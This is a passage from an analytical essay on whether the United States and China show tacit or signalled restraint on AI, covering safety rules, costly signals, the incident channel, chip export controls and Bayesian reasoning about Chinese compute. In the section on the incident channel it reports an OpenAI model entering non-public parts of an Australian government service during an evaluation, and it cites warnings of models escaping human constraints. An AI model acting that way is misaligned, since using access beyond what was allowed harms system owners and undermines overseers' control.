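which is 0.4 when *h* is 5 and 0.9 when *h* is 30. Cheap precautions therefore need no coordination, while expensive ones do. A rule that a country now keeps for its own sake may also come to depend on its rival if the race becomes closer or the prize looks larger.

### What happened when Washington repealed a rule

The question about repeal has already had a rough test. Biden's executive order of 2023 required AI companies to share safety test results with the federal government (CGTN, 2026). Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. China did not loosen its own rules in response. It began requiring labels that September and later regulated companion chatbots. China's compulsory assessments also did not stop Trump from repealing the American requirement.

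This suggests that neither country's rules depended on the other's. However, China had no close equivalent to withdraw, because the American requirement was meant to reveal dangerous abilities, while China's rules dealt mainly with content.

The state laws look like parallel self-interest too. State legislatures do not negotiate with Beijing, and developers would have to obey their laws even if China repealed all its own. The legislatures passed these laws while prominent figures in Washington were citing China as a reason not to.

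The White House Accord also requires nothing of China, although Bessent had ruled out a one-sided pause only three weeks earlier. The administration apparently considers safety checks worthwhile whatever Beijing does, but a slowdown acceptable only if both countries slow down. In the example above, it acts as though *h* were small for checks and large for a pause.

China's promise of faster legislation came five weeks after the accord but was not a response to it. The planning agency had made much the same promise on 31 July, when its spokesman said that AI should run both fast and steadily, according to TMTPost (2026). Caixin notes that the justice minister, He Rong, had spoken at the annual parliamentary session in March of speeding up research on AI legislation, so Beijing was moving in this direction before Trump signed even the June order. The repeated promises are also a reason to be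 cautious about how soon a law will appear.

Nothing public suggests that either country keeps an AI safety rule because the other does. This doesn't rule out hidden coordination, since Chinese policymakers deliberate in private and outsiders have to infer their motives from speeches and changes in the rules.

### Shared alarms and shared ideas

The two countries may be responding to the same events rather than to each other. One such event was Anthropic's April 2026 launch of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. PPC Land reports that it caused concern in Washington and Brussels, and Chinese officials also came to worry about it. The day before Trump signed his June order, the European Commission confirmed that Anthropic had agreed to give it access to the model. The European Union is not one of the two main rivals, so its similar reaction suggests that the model itself caused the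 alarm.

Another cause was the hacking that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. One victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Duball describes this incident as the start of the safety push that led to the accord. According to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, it also prompted Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, to push for a federal bill to include language on containing AI systems. An accident in one country can lead politicians in both to demand similar precautions, whether or not they pay attention to each other's laws.

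Ideas also spread between the two countries. According to Sheehan, Chinese policy experts readily adapt good ideas from the United States, and he would like Americans to do the same with some of China's. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Chinese industry commitments followed seven months later, so their resemblance to the White House Accord may come partly from this common model.

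Technical standards are another channel. China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). It has also worked with several countries on a guideline for the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data used to train a model. Engineers who work on the same standard may recommend the same precautions at home, even if their governments have no agreement.

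Similar rules could still help with tacit restraint later, as the Geneva Protocol did with gas. If American and Chinese regulators tested for the same dangerous abilities in the same way, a particular test result could become a focal point. Their current methods may be too different, and partly too secret, for that. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details of the federal process were confidential, so Beijing would have had trouble matching it even if it had wanted to.

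### Rivalry as a reason not to regulate

There is better evidence that each country's rules respond to the other's progress in AI, usually by becoming weaker. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) attributes this to the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, finds this belief in both Washington and Beijing, though the American record is much more open.

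In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state laws could harm national security, and Google wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it never became law.

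The same argument shaped federal policy in 2026. On 21 May Trump refused to sign an earlier version of his executive order. According to Newsday, he said "We're leading China" and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that winning the race meant clearing "bureaucratic hurdles" put up by state legislatures. When the White House announced the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

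In China, Xi has spoken since at least 2018 of occupying the "high ground" in AI. Before issuing their 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators dropped a general requirement for licences before launch and a clause on the accuracy of output that developers could not realistically have met, but they kept registration and security assessments. Scholars whom Abiri cites see this leniency as an effect of the race. Ordinary commercial motives could also explain it, since a government that wants a successful AI industry has reason to remove unworkable rules even without a rival.

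Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice rests on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that moving faster secures a lasting lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. The second is that regulation greatly slows innovation, but clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that racing without safeguards makes a country safer, although the dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would threaten that country too.

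The claim about innovation has some support from China. Sheehan says that its regulations did not dramatically slow the industry down. But Beijing had already removed the requirements that developers would have found hardest to meet, so this shows only that moderate rules need not slow an industry dramatically. The shrinking gap is weaker evidence, because it is measured using models that outsiders can test and may miss a lead that a developer keeps private. And a government that expects a decisive strategic advantage might think even a few months' lead worth having.

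Rivalry has not prevented all regulation. The ban on state laws failed, three large states passed their own laws, and Trump signed an order 12 days after rejecting the earlier one. But rivalry probably helped make the federal measures voluntary and light. Newsday reports that some people in the industry had expected the government to have more than 30 days to review a model.

Abiri also describes a reluctance in Washington to impose strict rules unless adversaries accept comparable ones. Coordination requires this kind of conditional reasoning, which implies that Chinese rules should make American ones easier to pass. Yet the argument persists even though China already has compulsory assessments. Some Americans may not know about these, since Sheehan says that each country's regulations are often "wildly misunderstood from afar", and better information could help if so. Others may know about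 them but consider rules about political content irrelevant to the race. If, as Abiri suggests, companies and politicians use the race as a convenient argument against rules they would oppose anyway, nothing China did would satisfy them.

### Checks without a ceiling

None of these rules limits how capable an AI may become. SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute only to identify the developers it covers, who may train larger models if they follow the law. The White House Accord requires companies to monitor their models' capabilities but not to limit them. China requires assessments only before a public launch, so a company can train a much stronger model and use it for its own research without an assessment.

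A developer's safety framework may come closer to a limit. Some developers have said they will pause if a model becomes too dangerous for their safeguards, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons.

Safety rules can still make a race less dangerous without slowing it down. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, two bitter rivals each chose a safety level of one half, which left a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If rules made both teams raise their safety level to 0.8, the chance would fall to 20 per cent, and each team would be as likely to win as before. But each would then be tempted to lower its safety level again, because a small reduction of ε would gain it 0.8ε from a better chance of winning and lose it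 only 0.5ε from the extra risk. Regulators can stop a company from doing this, but their own government may be tempted too.

The two countries' safety rules would amount to restraint only if they stopped developers from doing something that could help their country win, such as training a model that had failed a safety test or handing all AI research over to machines. China's promised life-cycle standards could extend its oversight to training, which its current assessments do not cover. To count as tacit restraint, though, the standards would have to require developers to stop at some point, and Beijing would have to keep them because it expected Washington to do the same.

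## Which signals of AI restraint are costly enough to believe?

A government will tell its rival that it intends to hold back on AI whether it means to or only wants the rival to slow down. Such statements are cheap talk because a government gives up nothing by making them. A costly signal is an act that a state would be unwilling to take unless it had the intention it claims. Domestic safety laws could be costly signals, but the current American and Chinese ones require too little sacrifice to prove much.

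### Four ways to pay

In 1997 James Fearon, who was studying how states show that they are willing to fight, separated two kinds of costly signal. A state can spend something immediately (a sunk cost), or it can arrange to suffer later if it breaks its word (tying its hands). In 2021 the political scientist Kai Quek added instalment costs and reducible costs. The four differ in when the state pays and in whether its later conduct changes the bill:

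| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does keeping its word save it money or trouble? | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A president publicly promises to respect a limit and would be disgraced for breaking it |
| Sunk | Now | No | A government builds a centre where foreign inspectors could test its models |
| Instalment | Later | No | The government pays to run the centre every year |
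| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost | A government deposits valuable assets abroad and forfeits them if it breaks the limit |

Quek's examples concern war. Building a nuclear base in an ally's country is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an instalment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because a state that goes to war recovers part of the expense through lower casualties. A state that wants to signal restraint needs a cost that it recovers by keeping the peace instead.

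### What a pretender would pay

Suppose a state wants to convince its rival that it will keep to a limit on AI. It may be sincere, or it may be a pretender that plans to break the limit once the rival has relaxed. Its payoffs, before it pays for any signal, might be:

| | Sincere state | Pretender |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to convince the rival, and both race | 1 | 7 |
| Convinces the rival and keeps the limit | 6 | 6 |
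| Convinces the rival and then breaks the limit | 4 | 16 |

If the signal is a sunk cost, the sincere state will accept a loss of up to 5, the difference between 6 and 1. The pretender will accept a loss of up to 9, the difference between 16 and 7. The pretender will therefore accept any loss the sincere state would, so the signal can't be used to tell them apart.

Suppose instead that the state deposits something worth 12 with a third party and loses it only if it breaks the limit. The sincere state expects to get its deposit back, so it still gets 6. The pretender would get 4 by making the deposit and breaking the limit, 6 by making it and keeping the limit, and 7 by racing openly. It therefore refuses to make the deposit, and the rival can tell the two apart. Any deposit worth more than 9 has this effect. If an open race were worth only 5 to the pretender, it would make the deposit and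 keep the limit. The rival then could not tell which kind of state it faced, but both kinds would keep the limit.

Better monitoring makes less costly signals believable. If the rival could catch a breach quickly enough that breaking the limit was worth only 10 to a state only pretending to hold back, that state would accept a cost of no more than 3 to be trusted. A sincere state could then prove itself with a sunk cost of 4.

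### Promising not to use a decisive lead

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this theory to the United States. They use "restraint" narrowly to mean deciding not to threaten a rival's survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy. They call such a threat "trampling". The United States could practise this restraint while racing to build the most powerful AI it can, whether or not China held back in return. It therefore differs from tacit restraint, though it could reduce the fear that makes tacit restraint difficult.

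The purpose of reassuring a rival is to prevent a war. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily bring a decisive strategic advantage, but a government that feared the United States would gain one might attack first. They reject the objection that reassurance is a concession, because the United States would also suffer badly in such a war. During the Cold War, American officials sometimes made a similar choice and designed nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

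Two problems make the promise hard to believe. One, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to deter the United States today may be trivial once AI has made the country vastly richer and stronger. In the example above, if breaking the limit were worth 1,000 to the pretender instead of 16, the deposit would have to exceed 993.

The other is the type-shift problem. Standard signalling models assume that a state's intentions stay the same, but leaders leave office, and those who remain may become more ambitious as their power grows. For example, when Trump met Xi in November 2026, he said that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Even if Xi believes this, he learns nothing from it about the next president.

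Patell and Guest find sunk and instalment costs poorly suited to signalling restraint, because an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding an early war and so will accept costs at least as high as a restrained state would. Tying hands is somewhat better, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States. Reducible costs are more promising because they do not depend on anyone punishing the United States. They would have to be enormous, however, and governments have little experience of using them to signal restraint.

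A state could also make trampling impossible instead of merely expensive, for instance by building only AI that reliably refuses to help with it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Developers do not yet know how to make a model refuse so reliably, and Beijing would also have to be sure the United States had no hidden models without the guarantee. A model that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that led to them, or help build a successor that would not refuse.

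Their proposals range from ordinary policy to what they admit is speculation:

| Proposal | How it might reassure Beijing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how American models should behave | Models would be more likely to resist helping with an attack on another state | Training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour |
| Appoint officials with a record of restraint | Their careers are evidence of their intentions | Power may change them, and successors may differ |
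| Tell more members of Congress about secret AI weapons programmes | More people could object to misuse | The change might suggest that such weapons are close |
| Require the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Ignoring Congress would carry a political price | A very short attack without soldiers might fall outside the law |
| Keep American AI chips in another country and use them remotely | The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked | The United States might take them back by force |
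| Build weapons that can fire only in response to aggression | They could not start a war | The weapon must recognise aggression correctly |
| Automatically lock or destroy American assets after an American first strike | An attack would punish the attacker | It would surrender sovereignty to an extent Washington is very unlikely to accept |

Holding chips abroad avoids a weakness of depositing money. If the United States got its money back on an agreed date, it could attack the day after. But it could leave chips abroad indefinitely, because it could keep using them from home.

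The proposal on Congress depends heavily on its details. A 2014 bill would have covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI-driven cyberattack might meet neither condition. Presidents have ordered air strikes without prior approval from Congress, including the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, so Beijing would have reason to doubt that a new law would restrain a president.

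#### When could such a promise be credible?

Patell and Guest conclude that credibility is hard to achieve if everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain overwhelming power. Even then, many overlapping measures combined with technical breakthroughs might be enough. Credibility is easier to achieve if a rival is unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, whether the United States is on course for one, and whether it would use that lead to trample others.

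Suppose Beijing puts the chance of each of the three conditions at 50 per cent, assuming the ones before it hold. The chance of China being trampled is then 12.5 per cent. If American reassurance cuts the chance of the third condition to 20 per cent, the overall chance falls to 5 per cent, which Beijing might accept instead of starting a war. If Beijing were certain of the first two conditions, the same reassurance would leave an overall chance of 20 per cent. The reassurance may also be needed only until China catches up or the balance of power otherwise changes.

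This is a good argument for modest measures, since Beijing is almost certainly unsure on all three points. It is less useful for preventing a race, because a China that no longer feared for its survival might still want the wealth and influence that come with the best AI. Washington is also least likely to adopt the measures most likely to convince a fearful rival, such as placing American chips under foreign control.

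### From Lima to Washington

The two governments' signals have required much smaller sacrifices. They held their first official talks on AI on 14 May 2024, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to "setting up the table", since it produced no major agreement. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi stated that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a policy the United States had already adopted in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

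More than two years passed between the first and second official talks. Xiao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents had involved frontier systems. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao argued that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

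The recovery began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, observed that Washington advertised the summit's deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine, and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

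Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the talks in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider trade consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the 2024 meeting.

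In public, Trump resisted new curbs. That week he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice) (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". The remarks differ more in tone than in substance, because Xi did not name anything that either country should stop doing.

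The governments' summaries of the visit agree on the main results, a dialogue and an incident channel, but differ in details. The American text says the two countries "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says they agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in November 2026". Neither text says what counts as an incident.

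### Shenzhen and after

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that Washington expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list these subjects.

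Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first version could cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign.

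The Chinese account does not make clear which he meant. According to the state news agency's official report, republished by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The report does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Beijing may have accepted the principle and seen no need to announce it, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound like a commitment.

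It is also unclear whether the promised dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" it, so Washington may count the leaders' discussion there as the November exchange. But on 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin published an essay by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next, with a caption that still described the next session as due that month. The two governments had agreed to create the incident channel, but that does not show that it works, and they had not said publicly who would staff it, what would trigger a warning or what should happen after one.

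That same month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

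### What did these signals cost?

| Signal | Cost to the sender | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 statement on nuclear decisions | Some embarrassment if either side broke it | Agreement on something neither side wanted to do |
| Xi's calls for human control | Almost none | Concern about the risk, but no particular limit |
| The AI dialogue | Small instalments of officials' time, and some information | Willingness to talk |
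| The incident channel | Almost none until someone uses it | Little so far |
| The reported agreement on military decisions | Some embarrassment for Washington if it broke it, less for Beijing | A shared principle at most |
| The *Qiushi* essay | Some difficulty in dismissing the danger later | Official acceptance in Beijing that the danger is serious |

A government that was only pretending to hold back would still be willing to send any of these signals. The agreement on military decisions binds Washington slightly more than Beijing, because Beijing has not announced the promise and so would lose less by breaking it.

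The *Qiushi* essay is harder to judge. A party journal's main readers are Chinese officials, so the essay is less likely than a diplomatic speech to be a performance for Americans. But China is behind in frontier AI and would benefit if such warnings persuaded the United States to slow down. The essay makes it more likely that Beijing understands the danger, though it doesn't show whether Beijing would accept limits on its own developers.

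Trump's refusal is more believable than most promises because a leader who wanted to trick China into slowing down would claim that the United States was slowing down too. But Trump may have been speaking to American companies and voters, and his officials were already negotiating the incident channel. His words are therefore better evidence that he opposed new limits that week than that he will always oppose them.

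Companies also claim to show restraint. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed its AI development before and would do so again. A company that deliberately slows down can lose customers and investment. But Beijing cannot easily check whether a slowdown happened or distinguish it from a technical delay, so it has little reason to believe such a claim.

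### What can cheap talk do?

Cheap talk is useful when two governments want the same outcome but doubt each other, as in a stag hunt. If one promises to hold back and its rival believes it, it does best by keeping the promise. In a prisoner's dilemma, it does best by breaking the promise, so its rival should ignore what it says.

Even in the stag hunt, a promise to hold back does not prove sincerity. In Katzke and Futerman's version, a state that had already decided to race would still do better if its rival held back, so it would make the same promise as a state that intended to hold back. Talk can help two willing governments agree on a limit, but each needs evidence beyond promises that the other is willing.

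Talk can also create a focal point. The 2024 statement gives both governments a short rule about nuclear decisions that neither has to guess, much as the Geneva Protocol did for gas. If generals in either country later wanted to automate a nuclear response, officials who opposed them could cite their own president's promise.

A public promise also gives the other side a standard to appeal to. In 2018, American prosecutors appealed to the 2015 cyber promise, but its wording left room for dispute. Bessent's two versions of the Shenzhen agreement would leave even more room for dispute.

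#### A warning that costs something

The incident channel could become a credible signal of restraint. Suppose an American AI system breaks into a Chinese network during a test that goes wrong. This is plausible, since OpenAI said that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack and retaliate. Tit for tat handles such misunderstandings badly, so a believable explanation could be valuable.

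A warning through the channel hurts the sender, since it reveals to a rival that an American company lost control of a model. This makes the warning easier to believe than a general assurance. But a government caught hacking on purpose could also use the channel to claim the hack was an accident. A warning would be most convincing if it arrived before the victim noticed anything and included details the victim could check.

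Signaling restraint will be difficult without agreed rules. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche pointed out that the two governments share no criteria for when to give notice and no understanding of how to respond. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Reassurance from an official whom nobody on the other side knows may do little good.

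Some Chinese commentators want stricter rules too. In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the mechanism could not rest on verbal promises. It called for the governments to define a major risk, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and set consequences for failing to report. Those consequences would penalize silence, so the channel would begin to constrain both governments. The post does not show that Beijing would accept those terms.

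#### Talking without accepting limits

In August 2026 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, said the United States should talk to China about AI but accept no limits. Talks can help even if they produce no limits. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The incident channel also requires neither country to slow down.

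But Beijing can read the same arguments. If Chinese officials think the Americans have come mainly to learn about China's weaknesses, they will say less. Bessent has said that the United States cannot pause because China will not. If Washington would refuse any limit, however, even one that China accepted, Beijing would have little to gain by sending a costly signal of its own.

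## Is a country holding back on AI, or being held back?

Promises are easy to make, so a government looking for evidence of restraint will watch for things its rival could do but doesn't. American export controls make China hard to judge this way, because a choice not to train the largest models would look much like an inability to train them.

### How much can inaction prove?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how serious the problem is. Call China restrained if its government is choosing to keep its developers from training the largest models. Suppose an American analyst sees a 30 per cent chance of this, and then a year passes in which China trains no such model. The analyst's new estimate should be

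0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*),

where *a* is the chance that a restrained China would train no such model in that year, and *b* is the chance that an unrestrained China would train none either.

If chips are scarce, China will probably not train such a model, whatever its government wants. The chance of a year of inaction might be 95 per cent if the government is holding back and 90 per cent if it is not. Seeing such a year would then raise the estimated probability that China is holding back only from 30 to 31 per cent. If chips were plentiful, an unrestrained China would probably go ahead, so its chance of inaction might be 20 per cent. A restrained government might fail to stop every company, so the chance of inaction under restraint might be 90 per cent. The same year of inaction would then raise the estimate from 30 to 66 per cent. These numbers are illustrative and are not based on measurements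 of Chinese policy.

The result depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is about 1.06 when chips are scarce and 4.5 when they are plentiful. The analyst would need about 28 independent years of inaction with scarce chips to learn as much as from one year of inaction with plentiful chips.

### The American controls

Washington has both tightened and loosened its controls since 2022:

| Date | Change |
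|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforces |
| April 2025 | Ban on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy earlier rules (reversed that summer) |
| Early 2026 | Nvidia makes the more powerful H200 for licensed sale to China |
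| November 2026 | Limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad |

In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the best chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne. But Chinese companies could use better chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres elsewhere in Asia. A scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, drew attention to these rentals.

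The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) responded with a rule meant to stop companies from getting around the shipment limits by using remote computing in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, equal to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far too few to train a frontier model. The rule also counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to split a large job between sites.

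Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists exemptions for US-headquartered companies that file monthly reports, and for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

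How restrictive these controls are also depends on enforcement, which outsiders cannot easily follow. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

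### How much compute does China have?

Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimated Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but left out smuggled chips.

Two analysts at ChinaTalk estimated China's total AI compute separately and compared figures only when they had finished. One added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and got the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s. The other estimated how much compute China's AI industry needed for its work and got about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, although the second analyst admitted that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

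A large part of this compute may be outside China. The Russian site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in October that remote access would give China the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the 2026 figure and ChinaTalk's total are both about right, Chinese developers have been renting more than a third of their compute abroad, and the November rule threatens much of it.

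China cannot quickly replace that compute with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia's output to equal 23 million H100s. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a chip's processor fast enough to keep it busy. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made supplies of such memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times as much usable memory as China made that year would raise that figure only to about 11 per cent.

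### How far behind are its models?

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary widely. A Mozilla report from September 2026 put China's open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance difference at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes a lag of several months or more. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

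These figures measure different things. A small difference in test scores can take months to close, and comparisons of released models leave out any that American companies have not released. According to China Books Review, Anthropic's founder expected in spring 2026 that Chinese and open-source developers would need six to twelve months to match Mythos.

The small gap is the main evidence that the controls do not constrain China very much. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argued that DeepSeek's success showed how hard it was even to slow Chinese companies down. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by contrast, predicts that China's chip shortage will worsen because its demand for compute is growing exponentially.

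Both could be right if Chinese developers kept up by renting chips abroad and copying American models. They had long relied on both practices, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. The US government and American AI companies are now trying to stop both, so the small gap of September 2026 is a poor guide to how China would do under the new rules.

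Money may also limit Chinese developers. According to Brookings, Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that cannot afford a giant training run may skip it even if chips are available.

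Even in a nationwide shortage, a government willing to take chips away from other users could probably assemble enough for one very large training run. If that means a China that was not choosing to hold back would have a 70 per cent chance of inaction instead of 90, the analyst's estimate rises to 37 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, the estimate rises to 45. China's inaction would therefore be stronger evidence about its intentions if the controls constrained it less.

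### Four better tests

Some kinds of evidence are harder to explain by a shortage of chips:

| Test | What restraint might look like | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when controls loosen? | China leaves available compute unused | Few H200 orders, but heavy use of chips abroad |
| How much does China spend on its own chips? | Spending levels off | Spending and production are rising fast |
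| Do developers withhold finished models? | A developer gives up a release for safety reasons | No clear public case |
| Does Beijing limit state projects? | Binding limits on military and security agencies | Broad statements about human control |

The H200 licences came close to testing whether China was holding back or being held back. IFP, an American think tank, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March 2026, then reportedly stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. Later that month, Nvidia's chief executive said that Beijing had given its approval and production would restart. But in November Bessent still saw a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips.

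When Beijing turned down powerful chips, it was more likely protecting its own chip industry than limiting AI. A country holding back on AI would presumably also try to stop its companies from renting or smuggling the same kind of chip, and Chinese companies did both on a large scale.

Spending on that industry also suggests China wants more compute. Huawei is on course to nearly double its production of AI chips in 2026. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, reports that Alibaba's capital spending rose 60 per cent in the July–September quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), partly to build AI infrastructure. Alibaba has also developed its own chip, the Zhenwu V900. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe satellite images showing that data centres had replaced entire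 villages in Inner Mongolia.

China might want more chips even if it meant to limit its most advanced models, because ordinary AI services need them too. Suppose a restrained China had a 50 per cent chance of spending this heavily and an unrestrained one a 95 per cent chance. Seeing the spending would then lower the analyst's estimate of the probability that China is restrained from 30 to 18 per cent, a much larger change than a year of inaction produces when chips are scarce.

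Withholding a finished model should be better evidence of restraint, because the developer evidently had enough compute to train it, but a company short of chips may still be unable to run the model for millions of customers. A company may also not disclose that it has withheld a model, so the lack of a public Chinese case proves little. Alibaba released its latest flagship, Qwen4-Max, in the same week as the American rule.

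Limits on a government's own AI projects would be the most relevant evidence that it is holding back, but also the hardest to see. Brookings notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for defence and attack. Beijing has agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it has announced no limit on the models its own agencies may build.

This evidence suggests that China is trying to advance as fast as its chips and money allow, but it does not show how China would behave if the United States slowed down. A government following tit for tat would race as long as its rival did, so China could be racing now and still be willing to slow down if the United States did.

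### Would America pass the same tests?

Beijing faces a similar problem when an American company withholds a model. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to Mythos after the model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, one of them 27 years old, in every major operating system and web browser. The users Anthropic chose could then repair flaws before attackers exploited them.

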